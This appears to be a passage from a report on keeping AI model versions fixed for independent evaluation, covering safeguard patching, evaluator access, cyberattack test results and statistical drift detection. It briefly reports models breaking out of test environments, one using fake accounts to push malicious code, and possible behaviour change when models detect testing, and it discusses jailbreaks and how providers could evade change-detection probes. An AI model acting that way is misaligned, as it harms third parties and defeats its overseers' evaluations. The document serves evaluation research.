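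The developer can still use part of the earlier half of the results by running the new filter over the saved answers. This works for attacks that the evaluator wrote in advance, but not for a tester who changes tactics after each block, because that tester would have tried something else against the new filter. A description of what each patch blocks is useful to attackers, so the evaluator can work with a log of only the time and a version code, and get the description later.

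The second arrangement is the isolated copy that the clause provides for. Only this arrangement lets an evaluator finish an experiment as planned and rerun the parts that failed. The copy still has its known vulnerability, so it must not be able to reach anything of value. With ChatGPT Agent, that would mean using dummy accounts and computers with no internet connection. Findings about the old filters also become outdated quickly, because there may be no customers still using those filters by the time the evaluator publishes.

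The third arrangement is to patch everything and then rerun a control set, a fixed group of requests that the evaluator ran before the study began. If the outcomes are the same, the study continues; otherwise, the evaluator treats the patched system as a new version. If none of n independently chosen requests has a different outcome, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the patch affects fewer than about 3/n of such requests, which is 1% for 300 requests.

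The choice of control requests matters because a patch usually targets a narrow kind of request, and 300 everyday questions could easily miss it. For example, OpenAI changed the point at which the GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests before releasing them, after seeing that they resisted jailbreaks less well, according to company documentation quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Control questions about cooking and tax would not have detected that change. The control set needs attacks like the one that prompted the patch, and also harmless requests that resemble them, because a hasty filter often blocks those too.

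| Arrangement | What stays fixed for the evaluator | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights, logged filters | The weights | Studies of capability | A patch splits a study of safeguards |
| Isolated copy | The whole configuration | Studies of safeguards | Costs most, and describes a system that customers may no longer use |
| Patch and repeat a control set | Nothing, but the evaluator may detect a change | Studies of the live product | Can miss a narrow change |

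For a study of safeguards, it is best to combine the last two approaches. The evaluator takes the main measurements on the isolated copy and runs the control set on the live product just before publication. Readers then get a precise result for one system and some evidence about whether it still applies to the one they use. A group that can't get a separate copy should accept the patches and rely on the control set. Every study should have the log, since keeping it takes the developer almost no effort.

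### Safeguards for people, premises and records

Most of the safeguards that Charnock and colleagues borrow from other industries also make the evaluator's job harder.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it can cost the study |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of staff | Deliberate misuse and theft | Delay, and the exclusion of foreigners or critics |
| Least privilege (access only to what a role requires) | Leaks of trade secrets | New permission for every unexpected question |
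| Monitored premises | Copying of files | Travel and staff time, which a second team must spend again |
| Query logs | Misuse and distillation | The developer can read the test questions |
| Expiry dates | Forgotten accounts that someone else could use | No access when a reader questions the result |
| Confidentiality terms | Publication of secrets or working attacks | Findings that stay unpublished |

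Two of these problems are avoidable. An expiry date should apply to a person's account, not the model. If the account closes on the last day of the study but the developer keeps the version in storage, a later team can get new accounts and use the same version. Deleting the version too adds little security, for the reasons given above, and makes replication impossible.

Query logs are harder to handle. A developer needs them to notice an evaluator who is misusing a helpful-only model. But if the people who train the next model can read the logs, they could train it on the test questions, deliberately or not. Charnock and colleagues recommend separation of duties for evaluators, meaning that no one person controls every step of a sensitive process. Developers could apply the same principle by letting their security staff, but not their training staff, read the logs.

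Bucknall and Trager proposed stable model versions together with strong information security. They would offer these versions at least to "sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects". This is reasonable, but in practice the developer decides whom to trust.

### How well the comparison with other industries holds

Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage the security risks of outside access, because banks, drug makers and others already admit outsiders under similar rules. The argument is convincing for trade secrets. Bank examiners read files that competitors would want, and escorts, screening and expiring accounts mostly work. Evaluators who only query a model take away less than an inspector who leaves with documents, because the weights stay with the developer.

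The comparison with bank examination is less convincing for dangerous capabilities. Unlike a loan file, an AI agent can act while it is being examined, and one has done something close to attacking another company during a test. Rules for visitors would not have prevented the three break-ins that Anthropic found, which it blamed on badly configured test environments. A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses is a better comparison, because its main precautions concern the room and the equipment.

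Inspectors of banks and medicines also have legal authority. No law requires outside evaluation of AI models, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio agreed on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. If a developer calls a restriction a security measure, an evaluator without legal authority has nobody to appeal to and can only accept the restriction or withdraw.

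Another difference is the small pool of evaluators. There are only a few dozen evaluation organizations in the world, and Robin Bloomfield, who worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies. This makes it harder to keep know-how from passing between rivals, and it creates conflicts of interest. For example, the consulting firm Accenture has evaluators inside Anthropic, while another part of its business promotes Anthropic's products.

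The comparison with drug makers favours evaluators on one point more than Charnock and colleagues say. Drug makers must keep reserve samples of each batch so that someone can retest the batch if patients fall ill. They don't regard these samples as an intolerable security risk, though losing a drug sample is much less dangerous than losing a frontier model.

### When a government decides who may test

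Even a willing developer may not be free to keep its promise. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models, according to a press release from the University of Surrey. One speaker in a House of Lords debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. The models were off the global market for several weeks.

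AISI had tested both models before their release, so it still had its findings. But an outside group that wanted to check them during those weeks had no model to query, and a contract with Anthropic wouldn't have helped, because a contract can't override a licensing rule. The paper that the University of Surrey was publicizing advises governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees might protect a government institute, but a university group would still depend on the developer.

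On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic did not give AISI the model to test before release, the first time it had left the institute out. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the US had the model, so Anthropic had not singled out the institute. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* suggests that Anthropic was following a White House request. British officials suspected the same, but nobody has confirmed it.

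In September, only another approved American organization could replicate a finding about Mythos 5.1. People elsewhere could test Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model and stricter safeguards, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere'ye kapıyı kapattı*. If Fable 5.1 did something dangerous, that would be good evidence that Mythos 5.1 could do it too, but if Fable 5.1 refused, they would learn about its safeguards and very little about Mythos.

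The White House request became public on 24 September. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An American official said this policy applied to every new frontier model. But only weeks earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either US authorities had already finished reviewing Astra or the policy was less consistent than the official said.

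Politico's report came two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI could presumably have tested the public versions like any other customer, but it stood to lose early access and access to versions without safeguards, which it needs to measure dangerous capabilities.

An "Americans first" rule also makes it harder to compare results. If the US testers find a problem and the developer repairs it, the British testers receive a different version some weeks later. They may get a lower score and be unable to tell whether the repair worked or the US testers made a mistake. To check the US result, they would need the earlier checkpoint, so the developer would have to keep it for them.

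On 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a day before Google introduced it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes this as the end of an American block on all testers outside the US. That goes beyond the evidence, because The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access in general. Narayan was confident about the current models but said that a country which relies on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The same caution applies to anyone who plans to repeat a study next year with a foreign model.

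### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the most striking results so far from models with their safeguards off. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. A model starts on one machine with no login details and has to recover the scrambled password of the research department's network administrator. AISI had not expected any model released in 2026 to succeed.

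GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and another run was cut short by an unrelated fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even with so few runs, 12 successes out of 12 imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

Those conditions were unusual. AISI switched off the cyberattack safeguards that public versions have. Nobody was defending the network, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A badly configured router also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to block. AISI plans to correct this in the next version, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

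To repeat the test, a second team would need OpenAI's permission, the same checkpoint and AISI's simulated network. Money is not the obstacle, since a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 at public prices and 12 runs would cost about $2,000. But a customer with an ordinary account would be testing the model with its safeguards on. AISI also used a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, so the tested version may differ slightly from the one on sale.

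The network also needs a fixed version. If scores fall after AISI repairs the router, the models may have relied on the mistake, or a newer checkpoint may be weaker. AISI can distinguish these explanations only if it keeps the faulty network as well as the corrected one.

Other evaluators can test the broader conclusion that the Astra models are much better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, as the security company Irregular did with its own tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra on hard challenges, and from 27% to 59% on a set of complete attack scenarios. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. Irregular's results therefore support AISI's on the direction and rough size of the improvement, but they can't show whether AISI made an error in Zero Energy.

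An earlier pair of results shows how little outsiders can do with only the published scores. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier AISI network, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) put the figure at six of ten. The institute may have used a newer checkpoint or given the model more time, or the difference may have been chance. Even if nothing had changed, a gap at least this large between two sets of ten attempts would occur more than a third of the time (p = 0.37). With a public snapshot, anyone could run another hundred attempts to find out.

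### Repeating a finding when the version stays secret

When a model version can't be made public, a second vetted evaluator is the closest substitute for ordinary replication. For example, in late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. After the incident with fake identities, both AISI and Anthropic examined Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they agreed that it was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested. Nobody could have narrowed the disagreement to these two explanations without access to the models.

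Anthropic was examining its own model, and a joint test can repeat a shared mistake. A stronger arrangement would give the second evaluator the same checkpoint but let it set up the test and score the answers without help from the first. Someone other than the developer should choose the second evaluator. A fresh setup is worthwhile because reviews can miss faults. AISI had reviewed its network, and the NCSC had helped to review the security design, but neither had noticed the router fault.

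Where no second evaluator can have access, the first can seal its records:

1. The evaluator collects every prompt, answer, action log and setting, with the scoring code and the identifier of the version.
2. It adds a random string, so that nobody can guess the contents, and publishes a hash of the whole collection with its results.
3. It encrypts the collection and deposits it with a body that neither it nor the developer controls.
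4. If someone disputes the finding, a vetted inspector opens the collection, checks it against the hash and calculates the scores again.

This would expose a scoring error or a later alteration. It could also expose missing runs, if the developer's query log contains more requests than the sealed collection. But an inspector can't ask the model anything new. The evaluator also can't prove from the records which weights produced the answers, and would need something like secure hardware to do so. And a collection from Zero Energy would contain working attack methods, so it would need protection almost as good as the model's.

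The remaining option is to wait, because much of the danger in releasing a capability to more people disappears once anyone can download a model that has it. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months on cybersecurity tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. If the lag is the four to six months that Haigh cites, open models would catch up between mid-March and mid-May 2027, though Haigh says only that this will probably happen during 2027. After that, OpenAI would have a much weaker security reason to refuse a second team the version that AISI tested.

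A fixed date would be risky, though, because AISI warned that its figures might not hold for sudden jumps like Mythos Preview's, and because cybersecurity is only one of the dangers. The developer could instead agree to reopen access when an independent body finds that an open-weight model has reached a stated score on the same kind of test. Until then, the developer would have to store the version and the evaluator would have to store the test. If both do, readers might wait six months or a year for an independent check of a result like Zero Energy, which is not much longer than peer review takes.

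## Testing whether the served model has changed

An evaluator who can only send requests has to judge from the answers whether a provider has kept a version fixed. Comparing one new answer with an old one isn't enough, because answers vary even when nobody has changed anything.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Random token sampling causes some of the variation. The variation that remains at temperature zero comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a computer that starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

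Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) showed that the order varies mainly with the number of requests a server is processing together, and not because a chip's cores finish their work at unpredictable moments, as many engineers had assumed. Servers group many customers' requests into a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A server would normally return the same answers if it received the same set of requests twice, but this hardly ever happens. A busy server therefore calculates slightly different probabilities from a quiet one. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can decide which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer follows from that token.

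To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers replaced the relevant calculations with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made processing slower. With a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

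LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running open models, built on this work. An evaluator who runs open weights can therefore remove most of the variation. With a hosted model, only the provider can do so. The fix guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software, so a provider that uses several makes of chip would still see differences between them.

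A drift test therefore has to compare two sets of answers, and the evaluator first needs to know how much two sets differ when the model is the same. The evaluator can measure this by running the whole test several times at the start of the study, at different hours and on different days, since load and routing vary. If accuracy ranges from 78% to 82% over five such runs, a score of 79% a month later is no evidence of a change.

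### 69,600 backend codes

Testing would matter less if providers reported every change to the system behind a model name. OpenAI's system_fingerprint field, now deprecated, came closest to doing this. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 values of this field between 11 March and 10 May 2026, using six OpenAI model names. They sent the same prompt from one American account, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed, in 116 bursts of 100 requests for each name.

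| Model name | Share of the commonest code | Distinct codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

The study concludes that even dated snapshots do not lead to a consistent serving configuration. That is true if every code counts as a separate configuration, but it doesn't show that the models changed, because the study did not compare answers. OpenAI has not explained precisely what the code covers, so a new code could mean new weights, a software patch or an identical copy of the model on another group of servers.

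Four of the six names returned more distinct codes than there were bursts, so some bursts must have contained several codes. Many groups of servers, each with its own code, were probably answering at the same time, since OpenAI was surely not replacing the weights between requests. Some codes may also reflect updates during the two months.

The codes still help identify which snapshot an alias points to. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, or 94% of the snapshot's codes. The May and November snapshots shared none with any other name. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which says the alias pointed to the August snapshot.

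Evidence about behaviour is more reassuring. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one host) and detected no changes. They tracked one of these, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, from June to December 2025. This was before the fingerprint study began, so the result can't rule out a change in spring 2026, but it suggests that OpenAI's dated snapshots can stay the same for months.

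### Repeating questions and comparing whole answers

The simplest black-box test, one that uses only requests and answers, is to repeat a control set before each new batch of measurements and compare the scores. Pozzobon and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for a commercial service that scores text for toxicity. If the questions resemble those in the study, the test shows directly whether the study's conclusion is at risk. However, it needs many questions, because scoring records only whether each answer is right or wrong.

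The test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, uses the full text. The evaluator collects answers to the same prompts on two occasions and measures how similar they are, for instance by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character. If k(a, b) is the similarity of answers a and b, the distance between the two occasions is

D² = average k within the first set + average k within the second set − 2 × average k between the sets

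If the model hasn't changed, answers from different occasions should resemble each other as much as answers from the same occasion, and D² should be close to zero. To judge whether D² is unusually high, the evaluator can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and see how often these groups are at least as far apart as the original two.

*DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a related test for open reference models that needs only one answer per prompt from the host. The evaluator runs the model locally, typically about 100 times per prompt, and finds where the host's token ranks among the local model's probabilities. If the host serves the same model, these ranks should be spread evenly.

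### Tracking probabilities and near-ties

A token's probability carries more information than the token itself. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token of output along with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These numbers fluctuate from request to request, so the method averages them. With ā₁(i) and ā₂(i) as the average log probability of token i on the two occasions, and n as the number of tokens seen, the test statistic is

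S = (1/n) × Σ |ā₁(i) − ā₂(i)|

and shuffling the answers again shows how large S becomes by chance.

To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding noise. They rated each method by the probability that it gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probability tracking scored 0.915 and would have cost $0.14 to run every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices. On the same schedule, a control set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 and would have cost $332, while Model Equality Testing scored 0.670 and would have cost $146. The researchers designed both probability tracking and the benchmark, and the largest model they tested had only eight billion weights. Still, a thousandfold difference in cost is unlikely to disappear on larger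 models.

The team then watched 189 live endpoints from ten providers for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked some of the providers about earlier cases, two didn't reply and two refused to give details, although one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. So there is good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show what the change was.

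Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log probabilities in that study. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without them, using prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied. Let d be the gap between the two tokens' scores before the software turns the scores into probabilities. At temperature T, the first token's probability, compared with the second's, is

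p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

If the tokens are tied, d is zero and p is 50%. Suppose a tiny update raises d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p becomes 50.25%, and an evaluator would need about 300,000 answers to detect the change. At a temperature of 0.001, p becomes 99.995%, so a few answers are enough. But if one token was already much more likely than the other, the evaluator can't detect the update at a low temperature, because the model gives the same token before and after.

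Exact ties ought to be very rare. In practice they are common, because of rounding and the same nondeterminism that makes other tests harder. The method has three steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that produce more than one answer. On most of the commercial endpoints tested, finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests.
2. Ask five of these prompts 50 times each and save the answers.
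3. At every later check, ask each prompt three times. If one token has taken over, the model has probably changed.

Three answers to one prompt would not be enough, because with a two-way tie all three agree by chance in 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of checks. With ten answers, this falls to 0.2%. Chauvin and colleagues instead average the results over the five prompts. Their method, which costs $2.20 a year for hourly checks, scored 0.9 on an enlarged version of the benchmark, and 0.87 even on models after a single step of fine-tuning. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero scored 0.61 on the enlarged benchmark at a similar cost.

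In a 23-day live trial, the test flagged persistent changes at eight of 53 endpoints. The host Together AI confirms one of these changes in its public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for a seven-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. Nobody has confirmed the other seven, so the rate of false alarms in live use is unknown.

Neither technique suits the newest closed models, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been removing the settings these tests rely on. The near-tie test also fails when the host hides the start of the model's reasoning, because the evaluator can't see the first token. Outsiders have therefore lost their two cheapest ways of detecting a change, though providers may have had good reasons for removing the settings.

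### Identifying a model from its answers

Other methods identify which model is answering. The best known, LLMmap, sends eight specially written questions, converts the answers into a numerical profile and finds the closest match among profiles of known models. It distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, according to Ristea and Mavroudis. Its designers wanted it to recognize a model despite small alterations, so it is poor at detecting small updates.

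*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) distinguishes between comparing an endpoint with profiles from the official source and comparing it with its own earlier outputs. Someone who suspects a reseller from the outset has no trustworthy earlier outputs, and so needs the official profiles. An evaluator who starts with a pinned snapshot on the developer's own API should collect outputs for later comparison on the first day, because nobody can collect them afterward.

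The newest method, from October 2026, works for both purposes. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The researchers ask five such questions, three in English and two in Chinese, 1,000 times each through a trusted endpoint, and save how often each choice comes up. To audit an endpoint, they ask each question 50 times and compare the frequencies with the saved ones using a chi-squared test, which gives the probability *p* of a difference at least that large arising by chance.

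They then combine the five *p*-values into one:

T = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], and the combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

This lets a single revealing question decide the outcome. If one question gives 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is about 0.0005, whereas the average would be 0.4.

The benchmark covered 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and all 240 ways of passing one off as another. For the four models that Miao and colleagues examined most closely, the test made the right decision in more than 99.5% of cases. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. However, the accuracy figure is a poor measure of false alarms because it averages over 15 impostors and one genuine model, so a test that always raised the alarm would score 93.75%. With only ten answers per question, the test scored lower than that for GLM-5.3, at 91.5%. The intended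 false-alarm rate is 5%, and the average *p*-values for genuine models, between roughly 0.5 and 0.6, suggest that the real rate is close to that.

The test also reacts to changes in the settings around a model. It often flagged an unchanged GPT, GLM or DeepSeek model as different after minor alterations, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter limit on answers. This sensitivity is inconvenient for catching a dishonest reseller but mostly useful for detecting drift, since an altered system prompt is a change in the serving configuration. Yet the test missed some large alterations to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash in every one of 100 audits, so a negative result does not prove that nothing changed. The benchmark also contained no lightly fine-tuned copies of one model, and nobody knows how well the method would detect a small unannounced update.

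| Method | What the API must allow | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Control set | Ordinary requests | Checking that the study's own result still holds |
| Model Equality Testing | Ordinary requests | Detecting a general change in the text |
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | Cheap, frequent monitoring |
| Near-ties | Temperature zero and a visible first token | The same, without log probabilities |
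| Choice questions | Ordinary requests | New closed models, and suspected substitution |
| LLMmap | Ordinary requests | Finding out which known model is answering |

### Subtle and deliberate substitution

Most of these results come from tests in which the server handles a probe like any other request. In 2025 Cai and colleagues studied providers who substitute a compressed model, a smaller one or an earlier version. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, Cai and colleagues concluded that software-only methods are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

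That finding is compatible with a method that can detect one step of fine-tuning, because the two studies set different problems. The fine-tuning benchmark left out compressed weights, and its probes were not designed to look like normal traffic. A provider that receives the letter "x" every hour can easily recognize the pattern and send those requests to the old model. It could also send only some of its customers' requests to the new model, which weakens the signal in any comparison of outputs.

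Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing the probes into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that the evaluator changes from time to time. If a provider has adapted to the public probes, only the private ones will detect a change. The private probes should also be sent from different accounts and locations, mixed with normal requests. This makes evasion harder but can't rule it out, so secure hardware that attests to the running software is attractive where the provider has a reason to cheat.

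*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated "shadow APIs", services that resell access to closed models through the seller's own accounts without documenting where the requests go. Their customers are often in countries where the models' developers don't sell access. The paper found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Among 92 projects that used language model APIs, drawn from two 2024 conferences, 21 relied on at least one shadow API.

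They examined three popular services in detail. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed an identification test and another three differed substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three services. Some harmfulness scores were well below the official model's, and others were almost double. A researcher who tested jailbreaks through these services could therefore have reported the named model as either safer or more dangerous than it was.

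Even if an identification test were wrong one time in twenty, 24 genuine endpoints would produce only about one failure, so chance can't explain 11 failures. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, that a low exam score could come from an unreliable service, and that three services chosen for their popularity can't represent all 17. Four of the 17 have since closed, so the endpoints used in some of those 187 papers can no longer be retested. A sensible precaution for evaluators is to buy access from the developer or a documented partner.

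### How many questions a drift test needs

Suppose that an evaluator asks a control set of 500 questions in January and again in March, and accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. If the two waves were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.74 × 0.26/500) ≈ 0.027

and dividing the fall of 0.06 by it gives z ≈ 2.3. A difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

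The waves are not independent samples, however, because the questions are the same. Most easy questions will be right both times and most hard ones wrong both times, so the information lies in the questions whose result changed. Suppose the answers look like this:

| | Right in March | Wrong in March |
|---|---|---|
| Right in January | 360 | 40 |
| Wrong in January | 10 | 90 |

If the model is unchanged, random variation should turn about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. McNemar's test compares the two numbers:

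z = (40 − 10) / √(40 + 10) ≈ 4.2

The same fall of six points is now very strong evidence of a change, with a p-value of about 0.00002. If the January and March answers had been unrelated, about 104 questions would have gone from right to wrong and 74 from wrong to right, and z would have been 2.2, about the same as in the unpaired test. Pairing helps most when the model answers consistently, because its advantage comes entirely from the questions whose results stay the same.

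Small changes need far larger control sets. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% level with unpaired waves, the number of questions in each wave is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 80% to 78%, n is about 6,500. A paired test would need about 2,000 questions if 10% of the answers change between right and wrong, as in the table.

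Frequent testing, by contrast, increases the risk of false alarms. An evaluator who runs 26 independent weekly tests at the 5% level has a 1 − 0.95²⁶ = 74% chance of at least one false alarm in half a year, even if the model never changes. Dividing the 5% threshold by 26 keeps that chance below 5%. Each test then needs a p-value below about 0.002, or a z of at least about 3.1. The paired result above meets this threshold, but the unpaired one doesn't. Weekly tests against one baseline are also not quite independent, because an unrepresentative baseline makes every later week look different. The baseline should therefore be several times larger than the weekly samples.

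Hourly monitoring needs a much stricter threshold. The log probability study monitored 189 endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hourly checks, and testing at the 5% level would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. They must have missed some small changes as a result, so their 37 should be treated as a count of conspicuous changes rather than a total.

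### Faults that change no model version

The Claude faults of August and September 2025 show that a change can be hard to detect with benchmark scores, even from inside the company. The routing error began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic shared work between servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share affected peaked at 16% two days later. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on every platform on 18 September.

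By a rough calculation, a control set would have missed the early stage. Suppose, for illustration, that misrouted requests scored 60% instead of 80%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 percentage points, and an unpaired test would need almost a million questions per wave to detect the drop reliably. At the 16% peak, accuracy would fall by 3.2 points and about 2,600 questions per wave would be enough, but only if the evaluator happened to test during the peak hour.

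Routing was also "sticky", so once a customer's request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests probably went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted, and some were affected much more than others. An evaluator working from a single account might have seen no fault at all, or a fault in nearly every answer. The formulas above assume independent answers, so they would have overstated the certainty of either result. Spreading a control set over several sessions and days gives a more representative sample.

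The compiler bug's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero because different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision. It added a workaround. In August 2025, it fixed what it believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug. This second bug appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

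Anthropic's own evaluations didn't show the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. By the time it published its account, it had developed more sensitive ones and planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. But when its product changes made Claude Code worse in spring 2026, its evaluations again didn't reproduce the problem at first. User complaints were the earlier signal both times. Evaluators should therefore read status pages and user forums during a study, but people also complain about models that haven't changed.

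### When a test fires in the middle of a study

The evaluator should pause the main measurements, save everything and immediately repeat the control set with fresh requests. If the baseline is large and an alarm requires two consecutive results at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.25% a week, or 6% over 26 weeks. Repeating the control set again a day or two later helps show whether the change is temporary. In their trial with near-ties, Chauvin and colleagues counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

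The next possible cause to check is the evaluator's own setup. A software library may have updated itself, or a default such as reasoning effort may have changed. To test for this, the evaluator can run a second control set on another model, using the same code and preferably a different host. If both models appear to change on the same day, the fault is probably in the evaluator's code. If only the model under study appears to change, the evaluator should look for a moved alias, a redirected name or an entry in the provider's changelog, and then ask the provider, giving the times and identifiers of the affected requests. Some hosts will refuse to explain, as Lambda and Nebius did, but a developer that has agreed to hold the version fixed is obliged to answer and may have to restore the earlier configuration.

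If the change is real and the provider can't undo it, the study now covers two versions. Regular control runs help narrow down when the change happened. For example, if the control results were normal on 3 March and abnormal on 10 March, the evaluator can assign earlier results to the first version and later ones to the second, and set aside results from the week between. Pooling results from both versions would produce an average that describes neither, so it is better to repeat part of the earlier work on the new version, starting with the tests that decided the conclusion.

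If a study compares two conditions, alternating between them throughout makes the results easier to salvage when the model changes partway. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a warning in the prompt reduces harmful answers. If they test every prompt without the warning in February and every prompt with it in March, they can't separate the effect of the warning from that of an update. If they alternate the two kinds of prompt, both are tested before and after the update, and the comparison remains valid within each version.

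The evaluator should write down the alarm threshold and the planned response before taking the first measurement. Otherwise, they may investigate drift only when the results are unwelcome, or discard a week of surprising results by assuming that the model changed.

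## Proving which version is running

Black-box tests can't show which model is running if the provider guesses the test questions and trains a changed model to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that even unlimited requests wouldn't help in that case, because the provider has tuned the model to pass the evaluator's comparison.

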